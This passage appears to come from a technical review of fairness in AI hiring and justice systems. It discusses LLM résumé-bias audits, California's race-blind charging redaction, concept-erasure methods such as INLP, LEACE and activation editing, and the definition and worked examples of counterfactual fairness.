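The classifiers in *Bias in Bios* learned about occupations only from the biographies and the embeddings. A large language model already has associations from its training, which an employer can't remove. Two résumé studies from 2026 tested how much these associations matter once the names are gone, and they reached rather different conclusions.

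*Small Changes, Big Impact* used a language model to write 100 résumés without names, one for each of 100 real job adverts in Singapore. The researchers then made 40 copies of each résumé, keeping skills and experience the same but adding four lines on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. In each copy, these lines suggested one of eight groups: men or women who were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. For example, a Malay man might speak Malay and help with crowd control at Friday prayers, while an Indian woman might speak Tamil and practise classical dance. Including the originals, there were 4,100 résumés.

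Language models identified the intended groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. So did 32 volunteers, which is unsurprising because the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical markers.

Eighteen models then acted as recruiters. In the first task, they compared each marked résumé with its unmarked original and either picked one or called a tie. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates in jobs that neither gender dominates were 64.8% for Chinese résumés, 60.8% for Caucasian, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian. Chinese and Caucasian résumés also came first and second in male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, but the gaps were about half as wide. Across all jobs, the difference between a model's highest and lowest win rates among the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points.

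Résumés from every ethnic group beat the originals, which suggests that adding the extra section helped, whatever it contained. This affects how to interpret the study's largest figure, a deviation of 0.702 from the ideal, where 1 is the worst possible. The figure comes from the second task, in which the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. If the markers had made no difference, all 41 versions for a job would have tied for first place. Instead, a typical group had a résumé among the top scorers in only about 30% of jobs, which produces the 0.702 deviation. But a difference of one point is enough to break a tie, so a model that scored erratically would do badly on this measure even if it treated all groups alike. The average gap between the best and worst groups, 6.3 percentage points, is better evidence of unequal treatment.

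Women did worse than men from the same ethnic group in the scoring task. In the direct comparisons, that was true only of Chinese and Caucasian women. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce any of the disparities.

A recruiter might reasonably value some of the markers for their own sake, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. The researchers therefore also tested four models on résumés that differed from the originals only in the line about languages. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the adverts required a particular language, but Mandarin could be useful in a country where about three quarters of residents are Chinese. The study gives good evidence that the markers change the models' decisions, but it can't establish that they do so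 by revealing ethnicity.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) removed this complication by giving every candidate the same language line, listing only English. They also noticed a flaw in how *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested which markers reveal ethnicity. That study removed one type of marker after another, always leaving languages until last. The F1 score for ethnicity fell from about 0.97 to 0.13 when languages were removed, but the other markers were already gone, so the test could not show whether hobbies and activities would have been enough to reveal ethnicity.

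Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a closing passage about community involvement and interests. The passage suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or faint cues. They wrote two wordings of each combination and one version of each résumé without cues, making 620 résumés in total. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. Deleting the language field therefore does not hide ethnicity if the prose contains clear cues. The average depends heavily on the mix of cues that Chen and Xiao chose, and real résumés may contain fewer or fainter ones.

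The models' inferences seemed to have very little effect on their assessments. When they scored résumés out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate.

Chen and Xiao got a much more alarming result when they asked models to choose between two candidates and forbade ties. The models then selected minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity vanished. When forced to choose, the models also overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first.

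Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it is a poor estimate of how the models would treat applicants scored one by one. But an employer with one vacancy has to choose between candidates, and a forced choice may show which candidates a model tends to favor when it has little other information. To test that properly, an auditor would need to present every pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of order.

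Forced choices can't explain the disparities in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, because its models could declare ties and saw each pair in both orders. The language lines and the choice of models may each explain part of the difference between the studies, since Chen and Xiao tested only open-weight models with up to 36 billion parameters. The results may also be closer than they look, because a group can lose first place by a fraction of a point. A tiny average difference in scores can therefore accompany a gap of several percentage points in how often each group comes top. Chen and Xiao measured top scores too, but with only 20 base résumés the results were very uncertain, and the ranking of the groups reversed from one model to another.

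The study's reassuring result is limited because all 20 base résumés met every mandatory requirement of the job. That left few borderline candidates, for whom a small bias matters most. The bound of 0.13 points also applies to a common effect, so leanings in opposite directions could cancel out. Still, the study shows that high recoverability does not prove unequal treatment.

### Scrubbed records of real people

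Both studies used invented candidates, so researchers could hold qualifications fixed but could learn little about how often applicants are affected. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues used about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). They removed names, locations and contact details and told nine general-purpose models not to judge anyone by protected attributes. For each model, they calculated the share of each racial group that scored at or above the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. The ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Only one model passed the four-fifths rule for race, though all nine passed it for gender.

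Real candidates differ in their qualifications as well as their race, so these ratios don't show that the models inferred anyone's race or scored anyone lower because of it. With GPT-4o, 76.6% of Asian candidates reached the threshold, compared with 68.5% of White and 59.3% of Native American candidates, so the pattern was not a simple preference for White candidates. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a company whose own hiring model had a ratio of 0.957 in the same comparison, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

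Adding redacted text can narrow a fairness gap. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) studied 471 clients of a charity that works with homeless people. The researchers asked Llama models to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing. The models received a list of facts about each client, with or without a summary of outreach workers' notes. The notes were short, and redaction had generally removed names and precise locations.

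For the model fine-tuned on the task, the summaries reduced the average difference between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate from 0.071 to 0.021, but accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.6%. For two models that were not fine-tuned, the summaries raised accuracy but increased the average difference, from 0.028 to 0.044 in one and from 0.012 to 0.039 in the other.

The test set was 15% of the clients, or about 71 people, so the loss of accuracy amounts to roughly one more person misclassified. With about four men for every woman in the data, the test set probably contained around 14 women, spread over four outcomes. One changed prediction could substantially change a true positive rate for women, so the improvement may be due to chance. The main tests also provide little evidence about unawareness, because race and gender stayed in the list of facts throughout. When Lee and colleagues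 left the protected attributes out, they found no consistent improvement in accuracy or fairness.

### Race-blind charging

Since 1 January 2025, California prosecutors have had to use redacted documents to make a first decision on whether to charge a suspect, before the ordinary evaluation. Penal Code section 741, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires removing "direct means of identifying the race" of suspects, victims and witnesses. This is close to unawareness in its original sense, since the rule covers explicit identification and leaves most proxies in place. Prosecutors may exempt some classes of crime if they keep a list with their reasons, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors*.

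The law followed pilots of an automatic redaction tool. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in a large US district attorney's office, where prosecutors used the tool to review more than 400 felony cases. It replaced race, names, locations, and hair and eye colour with labels such as "[Victim 1]" so that the story still made sense. A prosecutor recorded a provisional decision, later saw the whole file, and had to explain any change of mind.

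To check the redaction, the researchers tested how well a model or person could tell which cases involved a Black suspect. They measured this by AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen case with a Black suspect above one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with the full reports and other case details scored 0.92, and one with the redacted reports scored 0.75. A member of the research team who read the redacted reports scored 0.65 when judging them singly and 0.70 when comparing them in pairs. The alleged offences alone, which a prosecutor has to know, gave 0.63. The redaction therefore brought a human reader close to the practical minimum, although the model still used cues that the person missed.

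The pilot found no clear effect on charging. Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases that had a redacted review and 52% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of being charged were 0.9 times as high with a redacted review (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). The researchers had expected little change, because six years of earlier records from the office showed no significant difference in charging rates by race after accounting for the facts of each case. The pilot therefore can't show whether redaction would reduce bias in an office where bias is detectable.

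Prosecutors provisionally favoured charging in 68% of cases when they saw only the redacted report, but their final decision was to charge in 57% after seeing the full file. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that removing personal details may have made prosecutors harsher. They also offer less worrying explanations, such as prosecutors expecting the full file to contain more evidence than it did.

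Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, examined how well the law achieves its purpose. They developed bc2, a language-model tool that prosecutors used for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In reply to records requests early that year, 29 of California's 58 counties said they used bc2, 17 said they used something else, and five said they were not complying.

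Even the explicit words are hard to remove reliably. A redactor must delete "Will" when it is a name but not when it is a verb, and "black" when it describes a person but not a car. Walia and colleagues tested the redaction tool bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the United States. It left at least one name, mention of race or description of skin colour in 3.3% of them. Privacy Filter, a general tool from OpenAI, missed at least one name in 66.6%. An early version of bc2 missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man, and the researchers discovered this only by testing it on real reports.

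They then asked how much a perfectly redacted report would still reveal. A language model rated 1,445 reports for racial cues of many kinds, including names, neighbourhoods, clothing and ways of speaking. From these ratings, a statistical model estimated whether the suspect was non-White. The researchers simulated redaction by withholding the ratings for whatever a given rule would remove, and compared reports only within the same county:

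| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| Report after the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| Report after bc2's wider redactions | 0.627 |
| Only the alleged offence, county demographics and basic features of the report | 0.529 |

Relative to the bottom row, the minimum redaction required by law removes about 41% of the signal. The wider redactions, which also cover addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and eye colour, remove 43% of the remaining signal. Walia and colleagues recommend that California add these categories to its rules. Their figures depend on which cues the language model detected, and an experienced local prosecutor might notice others.

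They do not recommend removing every cue. If a report quotes a victim who speaks African American English, they think the prosecutor should usually see the original words, because changing those words could change the evidence. They also point out that hiding race does not stop people from assuming it. In a county where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume every anonymous suspect belongs to that group and treat them all more harshly.

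The University of Miami Race and Social Justice Law Review's *Justice without Sight* also argues that blinding the charging decision can't undo racial disparities that arise before a case reaches the prosecutor. A randomised trial could test whether blinding changes charging itself. Arnold Ventures' *Blind Justice RCT* describes one involving up to a dozen prosecutors' offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently finished a trial of this kind, but did not give its results.

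## Removing the attribute from a model's internal representation

Concept erasure alters the model's internal representation of a text so that an attribute, such as gender, can no longer be read from it. The text itself stays the same, whereas scrubbing edits it before the model receives it. Concept erasure aims at a stronger form of unawareness, because an algorithm looks for whatever numerical pattern predicts gender and removes it, so nobody has to list the words that hint at gender.

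### Embeddings and probes

A language model converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings, then computes more lists, called activations, at each of its layers. A list of 768 numbers, for example, is a vector in a 768-dimensional space, and each direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers. If a model's decision depends on a text only through one vector, and that vector contains no information about gender, the decision can't depend on gender.

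To find out whether a model's vectors contain information about the attribute, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that receives only the vectors and learns to predict the attribute from labelled examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and compares it with a threshold. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use non-linear combinations of those numbers. A successful probe shows that the attribute can be recovered from the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

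Modern models can pick up more information about gender than the results in *Bias in Bios* suggested, so erasure has more to remove. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict gender from the same biographies. It was right about 99% of the time with the full text. After they changed every first name to "Sam" and neutralised the gendered words, it was still right about 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the older network that De-Arteaga and colleagues used.

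### Adversarial training

One way to remove an attribute is to train the model against an opponent. The model has two parts: an encoder h, which turns a text x into a vector h(x), and a classifier c, which predicts the task label y from that vector. Adversarial training adds an adversary, a second classifier that tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same vector. The adversary learns to predict z as well as it can. Meanwhile, the encoder and the classifier learn to minimise

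L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z),

where L is the prediction error and λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts. The encoder therefore improves when the classifier succeeds and when the adversary fails. In practice, a "gradient reversal" layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the vector forward unchanged, but reverses the sign of the training signal that comes back.

If the adversary ends up guessing, the attribute appears to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this can be misleading. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, using balanced data in which guessing an author's group would be right half the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design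 as the adversary, on the vectors it produced:

| Task | Attribute | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the excess over guessing in the first row, but very little for gender and age. Removal was probably incomplete because the encoder is trained against only one adversary, which is itself still changing, whereas the new classifier can be trained on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the first-row figure to 54.8%. With ten, the network could not learn its main task.

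Accuracy a few points above chance could still matter, because each prediction used only one tweet, and a longer text such as a cover letter may reveal more. The race labels were estimated from Twitter users' locations and wording, so this part of the experiment mostly measured how well dialect could be recovered.

### Deleting directions from the vectors

Another approach is to find the direction that represents gender and delete it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and set that position to zero for words such as "nurse" that are not gendered by definition. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the edited embeddings still contained plenty of information about gender. When an algorithm sorted the 1,000 words that had originally leaned furthest towards either gender into two clusters,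 without any labels, the clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A non-linear classifier trained on another sample of 1,000 words predicted the leanings of 4,000 more with 88.9% accuracy. For embeddings from a second method, which gathers gender into one removable number during training, the clusters matched for 85.6% of the words and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

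The edit fails because it barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg's figures come from extreme words, including "breastfeeding" and "burly", so they overstate how much an ordinary word reveals. Still, a résumé classifier could learn from these associations, just as the biography classifiers learned from "husband" after "she" was removed.

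Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked direction with a search. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction w.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (w·x)w. The new vectors have no component along w, so this classifier now gives everyone the same answer.
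3. Train another classifier on the new vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

On word embeddings, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. Gender is evidently spread over many directions that people would not think to choose.

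Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to the biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. They measured bias as the root mean square difference between men's and women's true positive rates across occupations. Bias fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. That run used 300 classifiers, and removing a direction for each one can also remove useful information. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection, along the line between the two groups' average vectors, protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the other words less.

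### LEACE: erasure in a single step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one projection can be enough. Let X be the vector for a letter, and let Z be 1 if its author is a woman and 0 if he is a man. The covariance between Z and the i-th number in the vector is

Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) (E[Xᵢ | Z = 1] − E[Xᵢ]).

It is zero exactly when the women's and men's averages are equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds for every number in the vector if and only if no linear classifier can predict Z better than a constant guess.

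The first half of the proof is short. A linear classifier gives each letter a score b + w·X, and a loss function L penalises wrong scores. The usual losses are convex, which means that replacing a set of scores with their average never raises the average loss. Replacing each person's score with their group's average therefore gives

E[L(b + w·X, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + w·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + w·E[X], Z)].

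The last step uses the equal averages. On the right, everyone has the same score, so the classifier does no better than a constant.

Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the part of the rescaled data that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes one direction if the attribute has two values.

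Suppose that four letters have these two-number vectors:

| Author | Original | After LEACE | After setting the first number to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (4, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Woman 2 | (−2, −3) | (−3, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Man 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Man 2 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

In the original vectors, the first number minus the second is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so a linear classifier can separate the women from the men perfectly. The women's average is (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0). The first number has a covariance of 0.5 with Z, and the second has none. LEACE replaces the first number with the best linear estimate of it from the second, which here equals the second number. Both averages become (0, 0), and each letter's vector moves by one unit. Setting the first number to zero also makes the averages equal, but it moves the vectors by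 a mean squared distance of 6 instead of 1.

The guarantee applies to convex losses, not accuracy. After LEACE, a rule that labels an author a woman if the first number exceeds 2 is still right for three of the four letters. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way would not learn that rule, because training minimises a convex loss and a constant prediction achieves the minimum. The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the edit, so a probe may do slightly better than chance on new letters.

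Applying LEACE to BERT's vectors for the biographies reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, erasing about two thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could recover gender from the data as a whole.

### Non-linear classifiers and TaCo

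A classifier can still distinguish two groups whose averages are equal. In the example, both women's letters lie further from the centre than the men's. The rule "woman if the first number is above 2 or below −2" classifies every letter correctly, and a small neural network can learn it. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same problem in practice. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier to guessing, a network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender of 85.0% of the words. This matters for language models because the layers after an edit are also non-linear.

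Jourdan and colleagues designed TaCo to withstand such classifiers. They first split the model's final vectors into 20 components, using a technique such as principal component analysis. They then train non-linear classifiers to predict gender and occupation, vary each component, and measure how much each prediction changes. Finally, they delete the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation, and train a new occupation classifier on what remains. In RoBERTa, one component had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and reflected words such as "she" and "his". TaCo made it harder for a two-layer network to recover gender than INLP or LEACE did, for a similar loss of accuracy on occupations.

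As Jourdan and colleagues write, no model can recover the information in the components they delete, but the remaining components may also contain information about gender. The RoBERTa component most useful for predicting occupation had an importance of 12% for gender, and they acknowledge that gender and occupation can be entangled. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every non-linear classifier from detecting the attribute without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

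### When the attribute is related to the task

If a representation is to remain useful, the attribute will be partly recoverable from it. In the biographies, someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess their gender correctly 62% of the time, so a vector that identifies the occupation perfectly must allow at least 62% accuracy.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about linear erasure. Suppose that 60% of the men and 20% of the women in a dataset are surgeons and the rest are physicians. A score of 1 for every surgeon and 0 for every physician averages 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. LEACE rules out this score because it requires equal averages. One way to equalize them is to lower every man's score by 0.2 and raise every woman's by 0.2, so both groups average 0.4. Male surgeons then score 0.8 and female surgeons 1.2, so the score reveals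 a surgeon's gender. Avoiding such differences within an occupation requires giving up the linear signal that separates surgeons from physicians.

This may help explain why the gap in true positive rates returned when Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier, since that gap compares men and women within each occupation. The method proposed by He and colleagues removes differences between the groups separately within each class of the task and leaves the overall difference in place. It resembles equalized odds, while LEACE is closer to demographic parity. Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a partial version of this idea by training each INLP classifier on people from a single occupation. The proof by He and colleagues applies to any vectors, but they tested their method only on face photographs and chest X-rays.

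### Editing activations inside language models

The methods above mostly edit one vector per text, just before a simple classifier uses it. A large language model computes activations for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited all of these activations while the model made hiring decisions.

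They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With little other context, these instructions worked, and the open-weight models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race or gender.

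The edit has four steps:

1. At each layer, average the activations for prompts about each of two groups, such as men and women. Karvonen and Marks used invented scenarios for this, and kept the résumés for testing.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
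4. While the model runs, replace every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, which moves it to the midpoint. Do this for both race and gender.

In four open-weight models, the edit usually reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names and indicated race only through membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The direction came from scenarios with explicit signals of race, so this is good evidence that the models represent stated and inferred race similarly. An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly to differently worded prompts.

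The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. Setting the component along u to zero, instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. To use this method, an employer needs access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide.

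*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found that models favoured female and Black candidates, but that they penalised disabled ones. It traced this pattern to alignment, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Alignment shifted the internal representations of gender and race towards higher odds of being hired, and that of disability towards lower odds. Editing the representations of race and gender alone would not address the penalty for disability.

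In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied a direction for expertise rather than for a demographic group. They subtracted a model's average activations for statements by novices from those for statements by experts. Pushing the smallest version of Gemma 2 along this direction raised its hiring rate on 111 résumés from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%. Mentioning a user's income or race could also shift activations along the direction, sometimes with no visible change in the complexity of the model's answers. The evidence is firmer for income than for race or gender, because the caption of the main chart reports no significant differences for race or gender. A demographic detail also would not necessarily shift activations as far as the steering experiment did. Still, the experiment shows why removing an attribute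 late in the model might fail, since the attribute may already have altered the model's estimate of competence.

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless intervene at the last layer. They look for words such as "nurturing" that lead a model to guess that a person belongs to one group rather than another. They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to such guesses, or to differences in the text generated about each group, and set the most influential neurons to a constant value. They report less bias in three language models, with little loss of general performance.

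### Equal averages and individual outputs

Even perfect erasure only removes information about a person's group from the representation. It does not guarantee that each person gets the output they would have received had they belonged to another group.

In the four-letter example, suppose that Woman 1 would have written Man 1's letter had she been a man, and Woman 2 would have written Man 2's. After LEACE, a model that adds the two numbers gives Woman 1 a score of 6 and Woman 2 a score of −6. As men, they would have scored 2 and −2. Women and men both average zero, but gender raises Woman 1's score by 4 points and lowers Woman 2's by 4.

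Suppose instead that being a man would have reduced the first number in each woman's letter by 2 and changed nothing else. Woman 1's letter would have been (2, 3), which LEACE also turns into (3, 3), so her score would not change. The same holds for Woman 2. The four vectors are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which case is true, because that depends on how gender affects what people write.

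Removing an attribute from a general-purpose model can also impair its performance on tasks that require the attribute. When Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of a LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. Gender is less central to language, but a model needs the speaker's gender to translate "I am delighted" into Spanish. An employer can apply Karvonen and Marks's edit when the model screens applicants and switch it off when the model translates. This is harder if a recruiter uses one prompt to request both tasks, such as a ranking of the applicants followed by a Spanish invitation to the winner.

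## Counterfactual fairness: definition, algorithm and worked example

The vectors for the four letters do not show how gender affects what people write. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a developer to state an assumption about this effect and then judge the outputs against it.

### Structural causal models

A causal graph shows which variables influence which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds the equations. Kusner and colleagues write it as a triple (U, V, F):

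- U is a set of background variables, which no observed variable causes. They have a probability distribution.
- V is the set of observed variables, such as an applicant's gender and the wording of the letter.
- F contains one equation for each observed variable. The equation calculates the variable from those with arrows pointing to it, together with background variables.

Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the other variables. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

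The red-car case can be adapted to cover letters. Suppose that an employer can measure how assertively a letter is worded, X, and wants to predict the applicant's later job performance, Y. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, with equal numbers of each. Skill, U, has a standard normal distribution in both groups. The equations are

X = A + U and Y = U.

Men therefore write one point more assertively than equally skilled women, but perform no better. Assertive wording corresponds to the red car, and skill to aggressive driving.

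### Abduction, action and prediction

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. Suppose that a woman's letter scores 1 for assertiveness. To find out what she would have written as a man, the employer goes through three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the evidence. Here U = X − A = 1 − 0 = 1.
2. Action: replace the equation for gender with A = 1.
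3. Prediction: solve the other equations, keeping the inferred U. Her letter would have scored X = 1 + 1 = 2, and her performance would still have been 1.

In this example, gender and wording determine skill exactly, but in practice they would not. If wording also depended on chance, so that X = A + U + E with E another standard normal variable, the same letter would be compatible with many levels of skill. Abduction would then give a probability distribution for her skill, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5.

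### The definition

Write Ŷ(a′) for the output a person would receive if A had the value a′. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other possible value a′. Both sides start from the same evidence about the same person, and only the value of A in the action step differs. The condition compares distributions because abduction may leave the background variables uncertain.

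In the counterfactual, the letter changes along with the gender. Flipping the gender field while keeping the wording fixed therefore doesn't test counterfactual fairness, and neither does comparing a man and a woman whose letters happen to match. If both letters score 1, the woman's skill is 1 and the man's is 0, so a model that predicts skill correctly gives them different scores. Kusner and colleagues discuss this case in their supplement and explain that it compares two people, whereas their criterion compares one person with herself had her gender been different.

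An employer might still have trouble defending that difference to the man. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that demographic parity can require treating otherwise very similar people differently, which the law sometimes prohibits. The same problem arises here, since the man and woman submitted equivalent letters and differ only in gender.

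The definition does not require a model to be accurate. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed the criterion, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a model that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass. The condition is still stricter than requiring gender to have no effect on average, since opposite effects on different applicants can cancel out.

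### How leaving gender out creates a gap

Suppose the employer follows unawareness and predicts performance from wording alone, by linear regression. The variance of A is 0.25 and the variance of U is 1, so the slope is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8,

and the prediction is Ŷ = 0.8X − 0.4. Equally skilled men and women write letters that differ by one point, so their predictions differ by 0.8. The woman whose letter scored 1 gets a prediction of 0.4. As a man, she would have got 1.2.

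If the employer shortlists everyone with a prediction above 0.4, a woman needs a skill above 1 and a man needs a skill above 0. The employer therefore shortlists half of the men but only 16% of the women, although the two groups are equally skilled.

If the employer includes gender, the regression gives Ŷ = X − A, which equals U. Switching the woman's gender raises both X and A by 1, so her prediction stays at 1. That prediction is also exactly right, whereas the predictions from wording alone have a mean squared error of 0.2. Leaving gender out therefore makes this model both less fair and less accurate.

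This result depends on performance being unaffected by gender. Suppose that Y is instead a manager's rating, and that managers add η points for men, so Y = U + ηA. A regression on wording and gender then reproduces the managers' bias in full, with a gap of η between equally skilled men and women. A regression on wording alone has a gap of 0.8 + 0.2η:

| Managers' bonus for men | Gap using wording only | Gap using wording and gender | Gap using inferred skill only |
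|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

Unawareness is the less unfair of the two regressions once the bonus exceeds 1, but neither is counterfactually fair if there is any bonus. To remove the gap, the employer has to use gender to compute U = X − A and then predict the rating from U alone.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar warning about policing. A city that wants to predict crime may have only arrest records, and residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods get arrested more often. A person without an arrest record may have committed crimes that the police did not notice. If race influences where people live because of segregation, a model that includes race and neighbourhood will still reproduce the difference in enforcement.

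### Why non-descendants are safe

Kusner and colleagues' paper shows that a model is counterfactually fair if its output is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. Predicting only from the background variables U meets this condition, since no observed variable causes them.

To prove it, let W be any non-descendant of A, and fix the values of the background variables. The equation for W may refer to other variables, whose equations may refer to others again, but none of these variables can be A, because W would then be a descendant of A. The action step replaces only the equation for A, so W keeps its value, and so does any function of W. This holds for every possible set of background values, and both sides of the definition weight those sets by the same abducted distribution, so the two distributions of outputs are equal.

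A predictor can also be counterfactually fair when it uses a descendant of gender. X − A uses wording, which is a descendant of gender, but it is fair because the effect of gender cancels out. Effects rarely cancel exactly, and a developer has to know the structural equations to rely on this.

The result also allows a model to use causes of the protected attribute. If race is protected but the mother's race is not, a model could use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to the choice of protected attributes, and say that a developer should normally protect the mother's race as well.

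### The learning algorithm and its three levels

The algorithm, which Kusner and colleagues call FairLearning, takes a set of training records and a causal model that someone has already specified:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several possible values of U from the distribution P(U | x, a). This is the abduction step.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, one for each draw.
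3. Train a predictor of Y on the copies, using as inputs only U and any observed non-descendants of A.
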